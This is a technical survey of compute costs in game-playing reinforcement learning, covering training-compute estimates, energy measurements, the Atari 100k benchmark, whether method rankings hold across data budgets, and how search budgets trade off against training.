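| OpenAI Five | 770 | 6.7 × 10^22 |
| AlphaGo Zero | about 1,700 | 1.5 × 10^23 |

The largest training runs in AI were once for game-playing systems. In the dataset for Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, AlphaGo Master, a Go program from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero used roughly twice as much as Master later that year.

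Epoch AI grades its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which correspond to 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Totals published by the developers get the narrowest range. For OpenAI Five, even that range runs from about 260 to 2,300 petaflop/s-days, much wider than the developers' margin of 50. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3, so its figure for AlphaGo Zero could easily be as low as 600 or as high as 5,000. These estimates are precise enough to separate DQN from AlphaGo Zero, but not to determine whether AlphaGo Zero took more compute than OpenAI Five.

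FLOP totals for game systems may also cover different work, so a reader comparing two of them needs to know whether each includes self-play. For OpenAI Five, counting only the updates misses about a quarter of the network's arithmetic. For AlphaZero-style training, it would miss more than 99% of the total in Neumann and Gros's experiments.

### Measuring electricity at the machine

A small team can measure energy use directly with standard software. In *The Cost of Reinforcement Learning for Game Engines*, de Goede, Kampert and Varbanescu (2022) measured it for Hive, a two-player board game with hexagonal tiles. They trained AlphaZero-style players on a machine with one GTX 1080 Ti GPU and recorded GPU and CPU energy use separately.

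The Hive measurement covered the energy used in the first 10 rounds of self-play and learning, and a fitted curve extended it to a full run of 20 rounds. The estimated total was 6.6 megajoules, of which the GPU used 5.2 and the CPU 1.4, or 21%. The total is about 1.8 kilowatt-hours, as much as a 2-kilowatt heater uses in 55 minutes. Epoch AI's power formula adds nothing for the rest of the server when a run uses a single GPU, so it would have left out the CPU's share. The Hive measurement leaves out cooling and the other parts of the machine.

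de Goede and colleagues then estimated what it would take to find the best way of presenting Hive to the network. They had 120 possible designs and wanted to try each with 27 combinations of settings and 100 training runs per combination, which makes 324,000 runs. They put the total at 381 years on one such machine and 603 MWh of electricity, about what 90 Europeans use in a year.

The energy figure is probably too low. It works out to about 6.6 megajoules for every run, but by the researchers' formula for training time, the slowest settings take four times as long as the fastest. The average run takes 31 minutes per round, while a run with 100 games per round (the middle of the range they considered) and 25 simulations per move (the bottom of the range) takes 18 minutes. If the measured run was close to that, the search would use around 1,000 MWh.

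The energy used in training produced little playing strength. After 24 hours of training, the best design had an Elo rating of 1,063 in a tournament where a player that moved at random had 778. A conventional search program with a handwritten scoring formula, which needed no training, had 1,355.

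## Learning Atari games from two hours of play

Most research on learning games from little experience uses Atari 100k, which gives an agent 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. The benchmark limits play but not compute, and published agents have used from about 2 to about 500 GPU-hours per game.

### Where the benchmark came from

Kaiser and colleagues introduced the two-hour limit in 2019 to test SimPLe, their agent that practices inside its own model of the game. People learn Atari games in minutes, while the best agents of the time needed the equivalent of weeks of play. Kaiser and colleagues suspected that people learn faster partly because they can predict the results of their actions. If so, an agent that learns to predict should do better than other agents when real play is scarce.

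The exact limit was not critical, since SimPLe played almost as well after 50,000 steps as after 100,000, though it played poorly after 20,000. By 500,000 steps, it no longer outperformed PPO, a standard algorithm that learns without a model. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that the professional tester also practiced for two hours before setting the human scores.

Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games because SimPLe or Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, did better than random play on each of them within 100,000 steps. The benchmark therefore leaves out games like Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that begins with random moves almost never earns a point.

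SimPLe reduced the number of real steps it needed by using much more compute. Its model took about 32 milliseconds to generate one step on a P100, a 2016 data-center GPU, while the real emulator takes about 0.4. At those speeds, the model needed 135 hours to generate its 15.2 million imagined steps, and the emulator could have produced as many real ones in 1.7 hours. According to *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), which introduced the IRIS agent, a whole SimPLe run took three weeks per game. This trade is worthwhile only where real steps are scarce, as in robotics.

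### More updates, and the resets they require

The simplest way to get more out of 100,000 steps is to raise the replay ratio. At DQN's ratio of 0.25, an agent makes 25,000 updates in two hours of play. Schwarzer and colleagues' agent, BBF, uses a ratio of 8, so it makes 800,000 updates and learns from each step an average of about 256 times.

Compute grows almost in proportion to the replay ratio. BBF performs about 80,000 updates an hour on half of an A100, a 2020 data-center GPU, so a ratio of 8 takes about four times as much compute as a ratio of 2.

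BBF resets part of the network every 40,000 updates to keep it from overfitting to its early play. At a ratio of 8, this happens every five and a half minutes of play. A reset replaces the final layers with random numbers and moves the earlier layers, which process the image, halfway toward random values. BBF keeps the stored steps, so the network can relearn the game from all of them at once.

BBF adjusts two settings after each reset to recover quickly. Over the first 10,000 updates, it shortens the stretch of real rewards in its learning targets from 10 steps to 3, because long stretches speed up learning but leave larger errors in the end. It also raises the weight of distant rewards, so a point 100 steps away counts for 5% of its value just after a reset and 74% once the adjustment is over.

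The effect of resets is easiest to see in the two agents that came before BBF. SPR, from 2021, used a replay ratio of 2 and had an interquartile mean (IQM) of 0.337. The IQM is the average human-normalized score over the middle half of all runs. SR-SPR added resets, raised the ratio to 16 and scored 0.631. BBF reached 1.045 with a ratio of 8, mostly by using a larger network.

### Larger networks

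Making the network bigger doesn't work by itself. When Schwarzer and colleagues widened the layers of SR-SPR, its score peaked at one to two times the original width, then collapsed. BBF kept improving up to about four times the original width. The difference came from the stronger resets, a rule that steadily shrinks the network's parameters, and a slowly changing copy of the network that supplies the learning targets. BBF also has 15 layers, while DQN had three main image-processing layers.

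In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues published an ensemble that adds parameters by using five separate BBF networks. It used 8.11 times as much compute as one network, rather than five times as much, because each network learns from the average estimate of all five. That takes 25 evaluations for every one a single network needs.

Raising the replay ratio looks like a better use of the same compute. The ensemble scored 0.96 at a replay ratio of 2, while Schwarzer and colleagues got 1.045 from a single BBF network at a ratio of 8, which takes about four times as much compute as a ratio of 2. The comparison is rough because the scores come from separate sets of runs, and the ensemble might also improve at a higher ratio.

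### Learning to predict the next screen

Points alone give an agent little to learn from, because most steps in most games earn none. Many agents therefore also train on an auxiliary task that gives feedback on every step. SPR and BBF predict their own internal summary of upcoming screens, then compare the prediction with their summary of the screens that actually appear.

EfficientZero, an agent Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, does something very similar. When they removed the prediction task, the agent's mean score fell from 1.94 times the human reference to 0.88, and its median from 1.09 to 0.34. No other component made as much difference. The prediction task gives the agent far more to learn from at each step, because the summary of the next screen contains at least a few hundred numbers and a reward is only one.

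A second change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. This avoids needlessly hard predictions. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball, but hard to name the exact frame in which the point is lost. Without this change, the median fell to 0.55.

### Planning inside a learned model

EfficientZero also searches before each move, running 50 simulations inside a learned model, so 100,000 steps take 5 million simulations. These simulations use less compute than the rest of training.

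Ye and colleagues name repeating the search on old positions as EfficientZero's main computational bottleneck. The agent's search improves as it learns, so the moves it preferred earlier are poor examples to copy. For 99% of the positions it draws from memory, EfficientZero runs the search again with its current network and learns from the new result. Training makes 120,000 updates on 256 positions each, so these repeated searches take at least 1.5 billion simulations, 300 times as many as the agent needs to play.

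### SimPLe, EfficientZero and BBF compared

| | SimPLe (2019) | EfficientZero (2021) | BBF (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score (human = 1) | 0.443 | 1.945 | 2.247 |
| Median score | 0.144 | 1.116 | 0.917 |
| IQM | not available | 1.020 | 1.045 |
| Games above the human score | 2 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 26 |
| Environment steps per game | 102,400 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Hardware and time per game | one P100, 3 weeks | four RTX 3090s, 7 hours | half an A100, 10 hours |
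| GPU-hours per game | 504 (P100) | 28 (RTX 3090) | 5 (A100) |

Which of the two later agents is better depends on the measure. BBF has the higher mean and IQM, while EfficientZero has the higher median and beats the human in more games. The median of 26 games is the midpoint between the 13th and 14th best scores, which for EfficientZero are Pong and Q*bert. Ye and colleagues' main table gives a Q*bert score of 13,782, which produces a median of 1.09, but their run-by-run table gives 14,449, which produces the 1.116 that Schwarzer and colleagues use. EfficientZero's mean also depends heavily on one game, Breakout, where its score is 14 times the human's and supplies 28% of the mean.

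The GPU-hours in the last row come from three different chips. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper on the DreamerV3 agent, converts published costs to A100 time and gets 5 days (120 hours) for SimPLe and 0.6 days (14 hours) for EfficientZero. BBF takes 5 hours. Such conversions are imprecise. The DreamerV3 paper lists IRIS at 3.5 days on an A100, while *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it at the same 3.5 days on an RTX 4090.

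Schwarzer and colleagues reported GPU-hours beside the score because they consider computational efficiency an often overlooked measure, and because wall-clock time alone would have been misleading. By their account, EfficientZero trains in about 8.5 hours and BBF in 10, but EfficientZero uses four GPUs and about 512 CPU cores, while BBF uses half a GPU and one CPU. EfficientZero therefore takes 34 GPU-hours to BBF's 5. Even this understates the gap, because it leaves out EfficientZero's more than 4,000 hours of CPU-core time.

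### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still publish new Atari 100k results every few months, many from agents that, like SimPLe, practice inside a learned model. *From Observations to Events* (January 2026) tested new versions of DreamerV3 and of a similar agent, Simulus, against the originals. The best mean score in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (May 2026) is 1.645, well below the 2.247 that BBF reached three years earlier. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (August 2026) used the benchmark to test a change to the DQN family.

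A score below the record can still be useful if the aim is to improve one type of agent. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) compared its agent, Δ-IRIS, with four others that learn a model, and acknowledged that EfficientZero and BBF scored higher with other methods. But a reader who sees only a table like this could easily mistake its top score for the state of the art.

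Training time also varies widely within this group. By the 2025 paper's figures, DreamerV3 takes 0.1 days per game on an RTX 4090 and Δ-IRIS takes one day. DIAMOND, which produces its imagined screens with the kind of model used in image generators, takes 2.9 days. The paper's own agent, OC-STORM, takes 0.2 days.

By IQM, agents have matched the human reference since 2021, so some researchers have moved to other budgets. In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pan and Schölkopf train an agent for 20 million frames, 50 times the Atari 100k limit, on 47 games and match the score Rainbow reaches after 200 million frames. In 2023, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed the harder target of matching Rainbow's final score with two hours of play. BBF needed a million steps, or about 19 hours of play, to match the score Rainbow reaches after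 20 million.

### Can the trade-off be predicted?

If more updates can replace some of the steps, it would help to know the exchange rate before paying for a large run. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) fits one for value-based agents, the family that includes DQN and BBF. For a chosen level of performance, the fitted curve has this form:

steps needed = minimum + (b / replay ratio)^a

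The minimum, a and b are fitted to small runs. Suppose the minimum is 50,000 steps, b is 10 billion and a is 0.5. At a ratio of 1, the agent needs 150,000 steps and 150,000 updates. At a ratio of 4 it needs 100,000 steps and 400,000 updates, and at 16 it needs 75,000 steps and 1.2 million updates. Raising the ratio from 1 to 16 therefore halves the steps but takes eight times the updates, and no ratio will get the agent below 50,000 steps.

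The curve holds only if the other settings change along with the ratio. The paper's rule is to reduce the batch (the number of stored steps per update) and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) as the ratio goes up. With a smaller batch, the agent reuses each step less often and each update takes less compute, which offsets part of the increase from the higher ratio.

*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) also considers network size, so that a team can decide whether to use extra compute for more updates or a bigger network. Large batches hurt small networks much more than large ones. The best learning rate fell as networks grew, but a standard default worked nearly as well, so there is one less setting to tune.

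Both studies used simulated robots, so their curves don't give an exchange rate between play and updates for Atari 100k. The general pattern does appear in Atari games, where BBF's score rises with the replay ratio and each further gain takes more updates. The developers of IRIS made the opposite trade. They raised the number of steps from 100,000 to 10 million but cut the updates per step by a factor of 50, so the total number of updates only doubled. The IQM rose from 0.50 to 2.24. When the emulator is this fast, reaching a high score takes much less compute through extra play than through extra learning.

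The closest test on games is *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026). It uses Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game, and its fitted laws correctly predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute as the runs they were fitted to. However, the agent was of a different type, an actor-critic, which learns a policy along with its estimates of value. In Craftax, the best network size also didn't rise steadily with compute, so a team that extrapolates from small runs could pick the wrong size.

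### What a score on Atari 100k covers

An agent can have an IQM of 1 and still play some of the 26 games worse than a person. BBF scores below the human level in 14 of them, reaching 3% of it in Seaquest and almost zero in Private Eye, a detective game with widely scattered rewards.

Some scores also depend on human help that the step count leaves out. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road to score, and random moves almost never get it across. DreamerV3 scored 0, while IRIS scored 31, slightly above the human score, after its developers made its moves much less random for that one game. OC-STORM relies on people to mark the important objects in a few frames of each game.

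The choice of games affects comparisons between agents less than one might expect. Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF on the 29 Atari games that the benchmark leaves out. These games were much harder for BBF, but they were also harder for DQN, and on both sets of games BBF after two hours of play roughly matched DQN after 39 days. Having the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time made little difference to BBF's results.

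A low score does not always mean that the agent needed more time. IRIS scored 100 in Private Eye after 100,000 steps and still scored 100 after 10 million, while the human reference score is 69,571.

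## Whether the best method on a small budget stays best on a large one

A score on Atari 100k shows how much an agent learned from two hours of play, but researchers often expect the method that scores best there to also score best after 39 days of play. This assumes that methods keep the same ranking as the amount of data changes. Researchers make the same assumption in reverse when they choose the record holder on a large budget as the baseline for a new small-budget method. Korkmaz calls this the monotonicity assumption and finds it in nearly all research on small budgets.

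In an early comparison on Atari 100k, Kaiser and colleagues found that SimPLe beat Rainbow, the best agent of the time at 200 million frames. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, recount that a retuned Rainbow, known as Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), then beat SimPLe. They suggest that Rainbow's original settings may have been too closely fitted to the large budget, and DER's to the small one.

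### Learning curves that cross

A learning curve plots an agent's score against its experience. Suppose agent A learns quickly but never gets past the human score of 1, while agent B learns slowly and eventually reaches 3. After n steps, their scores are

A: n / (n + 50,000)

B: 3n / (n + 1,000,000)

| Environment steps | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 425,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
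| 50 million | 1.00 | 2.94 |

Suppose method A easily beats method B on the Atari 100k budget, but B easily beats A on the older standard of 200 million frames. Neither result can be predicted from the other. Counting the steps needed to reach a fixed score doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking depends on the score chosen. Suppose A reaches 0.5 in 50,000 steps and B needs 200,000, but B reaches 1.5 after a million steps and A never does. A looks four times as sample-efficient if the target is 0.5, but only B can reach a target of 1.5.

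Learning curves can cross in practice because some design choices speed up early learning but hurt the final result. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an agent whose network has a memory and trains on stretches of consecutive steps. Doubling the stretch from 80 to 160 steps slowed learning at first but made training more stable and the final score slightly higher. The gain was largest in Solaris, a game where decisions have effects much later.

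An agent can also change its settings as it learns, as BBF does after every reset. In Gravitar, Crazy Climber and two other games, Agent57 starts with exploratory play that gives little weight to distant rewards, then shifts toward collecting points and giving distant rewards more weight. An agent that adapts well can keep its lead on budgets where it would lose it with any fixed setting.

### Seven algorithms with little data

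Korkmaz tested the assumption by training the same algorithms on both standard Atari budgets. All of them build on DQN, which estimates how many points each joystick action will eventually bring. The dueling network, from 2016, splits this estimate into how good the current situation is and how much better or worse each action would make it. On an empty road in a driving game, steering hardly matters, so the network can learn that the situation is good without learning it separately for every action.

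Distributional methods predict the probabilities of different future scores instead of only the average. For example, an action that always earns 10 points has the same average as one that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability, but a different distribution. C51 came first, in 2017, and QR-DQN and IQN followed in 2018 with more flexible ways to represent the distribution. Korkmaz calls these methods high-capacity because they have more to represent.

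The table below gives human-normalized scores after 100,000 steps. A fifth of the games score below the 20th percentile, so that column shows how an algorithm does on its worst games.

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritized replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
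| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

Dueling's median is 2.4 times that of C51, and it does best on the hardest games. Its mean is about one standard error below those of Double DQN and C51, so the three are roughly tied on that measure. Korkmaz also reports that the distributional methods need orders of magnitude more samples to match dueling's scores.

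Distributional methods had been the strongest on large budgets, so later teams used them as the baseline to beat. Korkmaz also ran dueling, C51, QR-DQN and IQN toward 200 million frames, but published those results only as learning curves, so it is hard to say how much the ranking reverses between small and large budgets.

The three distributional methods finish in order of age, with the oldest first. But DQN, the oldest and simplest method of all, comes last on every measure, so simplicity alone doesn't explain dueling's lead. One possible explanation is dueling's split estimate. In *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values*, Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues studied two families of algorithms that learn the value of situations as well as actions. Only one family offered a major benefit over Q-learning, the method behind DQN. Like dueling, that family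 learns how much better or worse each action is than the situation's overall value.

For the small budget, Korkmaz gave all seven algorithms the settings of DrQ, an agent built on a dueling network. Those settings may also have helped the dueling network most. DER, a distributional agent, had already gained a lot from settings of its own.

Korkmaz also objects to the choice of games, because the benchmark left out any game that neither SimPLe nor Rainbow learned, even if a dueling network would have learned it.

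### The dispute over DrQ

Korkmaz uses DrQ as the main example of a poorly chosen baseline. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, built it by making a simple change to a DQN-type agent. Each time the agent learns from a stored screen, it first shifts the image by up to four pixels in a random direction. The shift doesn't change the right move, so the network trains on many slightly different copies of each screen and is less likely to memorize them.

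According to Korkmaz, the published version of DrQ reported gains of 82% over DER and 35% over OTRainbow, another retuned Rainbow. In Korkmaz's runs, the plain dueling network scored 11% below that version and 15% above a later reimplementation of DrQ. If these results hold, most of the reported gain came from the dueling network, and image shifting added little or nothing.

The 82% figure is relative to DER and the 11% figure is relative to dueling, so the two are not directly comparable. The 82% is also higher than the gap in the 2020 preprint, where DrQ's median of 0.268 is 66% above DER's 0.161.

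The DrQ preprint by Kostrikov and colleagues compares the agent with the dueling algorithm underneath it, although Korkmaz says the DrQ paper never did. Without image shifting, their agent, which combines a dueling network with two other standard improvements, had a median score of 0.058. Adding the shifts raised it 4.6-fold, to 0.268. Korkmaz's dueling network scored 0.230 with what should be the same settings, about four times the preprint's figure. How much image shifting helps depends mostly on which of these two baselines is right, and we can't tell that from the two papers.

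Small differences in setup could account for some of the gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) tested DrQ(ε), a variant that differs from DrQ only in how often it moves at random. Its share of random moves falls to 1% during training, compared with 10% for DrQ, and is 0.1% in the final test, compared with 5%. Schwarzer and colleagues cite DrQ(ε) and DER as agents that outperformed existing methods through changes of settings alone.

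Gaps of 11% or 15% are also small for a median over 26 games, which is the average of the middle two scores. For DrQ in the preprint, those are 0.24 in Up'n Down and 0.30 in Kangaroo. If DrQ had also scored 0.24 in Kangaroo, its median would have been 11% lower.

### The theorem

Korkmaz also proves that a reversal is possible in a simplified setting. A small model has few numbers to learn, so it learns quickly, but it can't represent the game exactly, so some error always remains. A large model needs more games to learn but ends up with smaller errors, so it overtakes the small model once there are enough games.

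In the formal version, an agent plays K games of H moves each. It estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of d features, which are numbers that describe the situation and the action, and it has to learn the weights. The approximation error I, known as the inherent Bellman error, measures how inaccurate such sums remain even with the best weights. Regret is the total number of points the agent loses over the K games compared with perfect play. In 2020, Andrea Zanette and colleagues proved that the best achievable regret in the worst case is, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

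H × (d√K + √d × I × K)

Dividing by the number of moves, H × K, gives the average loss per move:

d/√K + √d × I

The loss per move has two parts: one from having to learn the weights, which shrinks as the agent plays more games, and one from approximation error, which stays the same. For example, a small model might have 32 features and a permanent loss of 0.1 per move, while a large one might have 100 features and a permanent loss of 0.01.

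| Games played | Loss per move, small model | Loss per move, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 570,000 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 100 million | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The theorem generalizes this example. Take a large model with d_α features and any ε > 0, and give the small model d_β = d_α^(1−ε/2) features. Then there are approximation errors I_β > I_α and thresholds K_low < K_high with these properties:

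- Below K_low, some algorithm achieves a regret R_low on every problem in the small model's class. Every algorithm has a regret of at least about d_β^(ε/2) × R_low on some problem in the large model's class.
- Above K_high, some algorithm achieves a regret R_high on every problem in the large model's class. Every algorithm has a regret of at least about d_α^ε × R_high on some problem in the small model's class.

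In the proof, K_low = d_α^(2+ε) and K_high = d_α^(2+4ε), with errors chosen so that the permanent loss is d_α^(−ε) for the small model and d_α^(−2ε) for the large one. Below K_low, the small model's regret comes mostly from learning and is about H × d_β√K. The large model's regret is at least H × d_α√K, which is more because d_α is larger than d_β. Above K_high, permanent losses account for most of the regret, and the small model's are d_α^ε times the large model's.

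With 100 features and ε = 0.5, these formulas give the two models in the table. K_low is 100,000 games and K_high is 100 million. Below K_low the small model is ahead by a factor of about 2.4, and above K_high the large model is ahead by a factor of 10.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem compares the hardest problems in two classes, not two agents on one game. Korkmaz answers that all the problems share the same transitions (the rules for which situation follows from which action), apart from the names of situations and actions, so they can be treated as one environment described by models of different sizes. But we can't infer from a worst-case result how often such a reversal happens in practice.

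The theorem also has little bearing on very small budgets, because its lower bound on regret holds only once the number of games, K, exceeds roughly d_α², where d_α is the large model's number of features. For a model with 100 features, that is 10,000 games. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a few hundred games as typical for sample-efficient learning. At 400 games, the bound applies only if the large model has at most about 20 features, while the networks in Atari research have hundreds of thousands of parameters or more. Those networks also learn their own features, whereas the theorem assumes fixed features.

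Korkmaz also argues that distributional methods can need more samples to tell similar actions apart. When the average scores of two actions differ by a small amount ε, an error of ε in one predicted distribution can be enough to make the worse action look better. Learning a distribution over k fixed values to that accuracy takes around k/ε² samples. C51 uses 51 values, so a gap of 0.1 would require about 5,100 samples, compared with roughly 100 to estimate a plain average. But an error of that size doesn't always change the order of the actions, because a network can get the shape of a distribution wrong and still get its average right.

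### Large networks on two hours of play

BBF's success on Atari 100k is evidence against a general rule that small models suit small budgets. It held the record in 2024 with a network much larger than usual. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, lists ten tricks behind BBF's results in order of importance, with the larger network first. The last two are the dueling network, which did best in Korkmaz's table, and distributional learning, the kind of method that did poorly there.

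Larger networks seem to do worse mainly when nothing else prevents overfitting. Kostrikov and colleagues trained simulated robots from images, using image-processing networks of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. The larger networks did worse on unshifted images, but shifting the images improved networks of all sizes and brought them to about the same performance. BBF relies on other protections against overfitting, such as its resets.

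The number of parameters isn't a reliable guide to performance either. Schwarzer and colleagues compared the older three-layer design with BBF's 15-layer one at several widths. The older design had about 50% more parameters at each width but scored lower.

BBF also benefits from predicting upcoming screens. This would probably help very little in the theorem's problems, which have essentially the same transitions and differ in their rewards. The amount of data a larger model needs to overtake a smaller one therefore depends on the rest of the agent as well as on the model's size.

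### Order changes on larger budgets

Schwarzer and colleagues tested whether the ranking of three related agents, SPR, SR-SPR and BBF, would hold on ten times the usual budget. They trained each for a million steps on 55 Atari games with unchanged settings. SR-SPR, which is SPR with resets added, clearly led SPR at first, but both stagnated and the lead faded by the end. BBF stayed ahead of both.

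Agent57 and its faster successor, MEME, were trained on much larger budgets. Agent57 learns 32 ways of playing, from very exploratory to purely point-seeking, and a controller chooses among them based on the scores they earn. Badia and colleagues report that it beat the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but that the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames. Skiing penalizes missed gates only at the end of the run, so it is hard to tell which turn caused each penalty.

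Kapturowski and colleagues compared MEME with Agent57, MuZero and Muesli, another DeepMind agent. The scores below are percentages of the human score. The 5th percentile is the score that a twentieth of the games fall below.

| Agent | Frames per game | Games above human | Mean | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEME | 200 million | 54 | 3,305% | 848% | 100% |
| Muesli | 200 million | 52 | 2,523% | 1,077% | 15% |
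| MuZero | 200 million | 49 | 2,856% | 1,006% | 28% |
| MEME | 1 billion | 57 | 4,087% | 1,185% | 119% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 51 | 4,998% | 2,041% | 0% |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 116% |

At 200 million frames, MEME ranks first on every measure except the median, where it ranks last, so the best agent depends on the measure even at a single budget.

MuZero's median score doubled with a hundred times as many frames, but it beat the human score in only two more games. The two results come from different published versions of MuZero, so the comparison is approximate. The extra play mostly raised scores in games MuZero already played well. Badia and colleagues point out that it reached 27,469% of the human score in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture.

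MEME reached the human score sooner than Agent57 in all 57 games, with 63 times fewer frames on average. It is unknown whether MEME would keep this lead with more training. Agent57's mean and median scores after 90 billion frames are higher than MEME's after 1 billion, but the published comparison doesn't include MEME at a budget close to Agent57's.

### Inferring from one budget

A result at one budget shows which agent did better with that amount of play, those settings and those games. It is weaker evidence about other budgets, and the more they differ from the one tested, the weaker it gets. Resets gave SR-SPR a lead over SPR that disappeared within a tenfold change in budget, and Atari's two standard budgets differ by a factor of 500.

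Learning curves help, because an agent whose score is still rising may overtake one that has leveled off. But the first 100,000 steps of a long run are a poor guide to what an algorithm could do if it were tuned for only 100,000 steps. Rainbow looked weak early in training until a team retuned it for the small budget. To test whether settings carry over between budgets, Obando-Ceron and colleagues varied 12 settings of DER and DrQ(ε) on 26 games. They trained at both 100,000 steps and 40 million frames, and measured whether the values of each setting ranked in the same order at both budgets. The study took 108,000 training runs.

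A comparison is also more informative if it includes the algorithm that the new method modifies, as Korkmaz recommends. If DrQ beats DER, the reason could be image shifting, the dueling network or the settings. Comparing DrQ with and without image shifting isolates the effect of the shifting, if both versions are well tuned.

Testing a method at a second budget can take fairly little compute. Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF for a million steps at a replay ratio of 2, which took only 2.5 times as much compute as the usual 100,000 steps at a ratio of 8.

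## Compute spent while playing: search, clocks and match conditions

The strength of a finished player that searches depends on how much compute it uses per move, so its rating is incomplete without the search budget used to obtain it.

### One network, five ratings

Search added almost 1,600 Elo to Braun's chess network, and tests at several search budgets show where the gain came from. The network has 6.32 million parameters. Training took 2.5 days on a rented machine with eight RTX 4070 SUPER graphics cards and cost $43.20, at $0.72 an hour. Braun estimated that the 3.25 million training games used 100 billion simulations by multiplying 209 million stored positions by an assumed average of 500 simulations each.

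Braun then froze the network and played it against Stockfish 13 at five levels of search. Each match had 100 games from 50 openings, with each side playing each opening once as White. Stockfish could examine only a fixed number of positions per move, and Braun took its rating at each limit from a published test, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*. Braun played two matches per level and used the one with the score closer to 50%.

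| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over previous level | Stockfish's positions per move | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | 1,000 | 44% |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 10,000 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 50,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 100,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 200,000 | 53% |

If the network scores a fraction s against an opponent rated R, inverting the Elo formula gives it a rating of R + 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)). Stockfish is rated 3,230 at 200,000 positions, so a network that scores 53% against it is rated 3,230 + 21 = 3,251.

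The network gained an average of 265 points for each tenfold increase from 100 to 100,000 simulations, but the first increase gave 469 points and the last only 137. The gains depended on the opponent, and were 495, 245 and 179 against the other Stockfish limits.

The gains from more search shrink because fewer of the network's choices are left to correct. Raising the number of simulations from 600 to 10,000 changed the chosen move in only 28% of positions.

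In simpler games, more search can stop improving play much sooner. *AlphaDDA* (2021) varied the number of simulations used by trained AlphaZero players and found no significant improvement beyond about 40 in Connect Four and 200 in Othello.

Braun's own training charts show the network at roughly 2,400, because the tests during training allowed only 64 simulations per move. The final rating of 3,251 is for nearly the same network. By then, 9.2 further hours of training raised the average rating in these tests by only 3 points.

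### Fixing simulations instead of seconds

Braun fixed the number of simulations per move so that the player would search the same amount on any machine. A faster graphics card finishes sooner but doesn't search more, and other programs running in the background can't weaken the player. If the limit were five seconds per move, the rating would depend on the graphics card as well as the network.

Braun estimates that 100,000 simulations take 3.5 seconds on one RTX 4070 SUPER. Braun extrapolated this figure from an older, slower version of the software and never timed it directly.

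Even with a fixed number of simulations per move, a program's strength can depend on how many it runs at once. Graphics cards work best on many positions at once, so a program can start several simulations before the results of earlier ones arrive. Each simulation then has less information about where to look. With 1,000 simulations per move, running 16 at a time cut the length of a match from about 18 minutes to under 2 and lowered the rating by 45 points, which is within the margin of error. With 100 simulations per move, it lowered the rating by about 235 points. Braun ran 16 at a time only at the 100,000-simulation level, where there are enough simulations to make up for some poor choices.

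### Trading training for search in Hex

A team that wants a stronger player can train it longer or let it search more. In 2021, Jones measured how these two uses of compute trade off in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Training took about 500 hours on RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, and the matches to rate the players took another 100.

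During training, every player used 64 simulations per move. Jones then varied the search of finished 9×9 players between 1 and 512 and fitted this rule, with logarithms to base 10 and perfect play at an Elo of zero:

log(play-time compute) = −1.2 × log(training compute) + 0.004 × Elo + 29

Since 10^1.2 is about 15, the −1.2 means that ten times as much training cuts the play-time compute needed to reach the same Elo by a factor of about 15. Ten times as much play-time compute adds 250 Elo if training stays the same, and ten times as much training adds 300 if play-time compute stays the same.

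The last figure is lower than the 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training that Jones reports elsewhere in the study, probably because that result comes from players that all used 64 simulations. The better-trained players often had larger networks, so they also used more compute per simulation.

Jones had expected compute used during play to improve results much more than the same amount used for training. Search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. Extra training can replace search only down to one evaluation per move, the least a player can use.

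Extra training happens once but saves compute on every move, so the better choice depends on how much the program will play. Using ten times the training compute adds nine times the original amount and saves 14/15 of the compute on each later move. Total compute is lower once the original player would have used more than about 9.6 times its training compute on moves.

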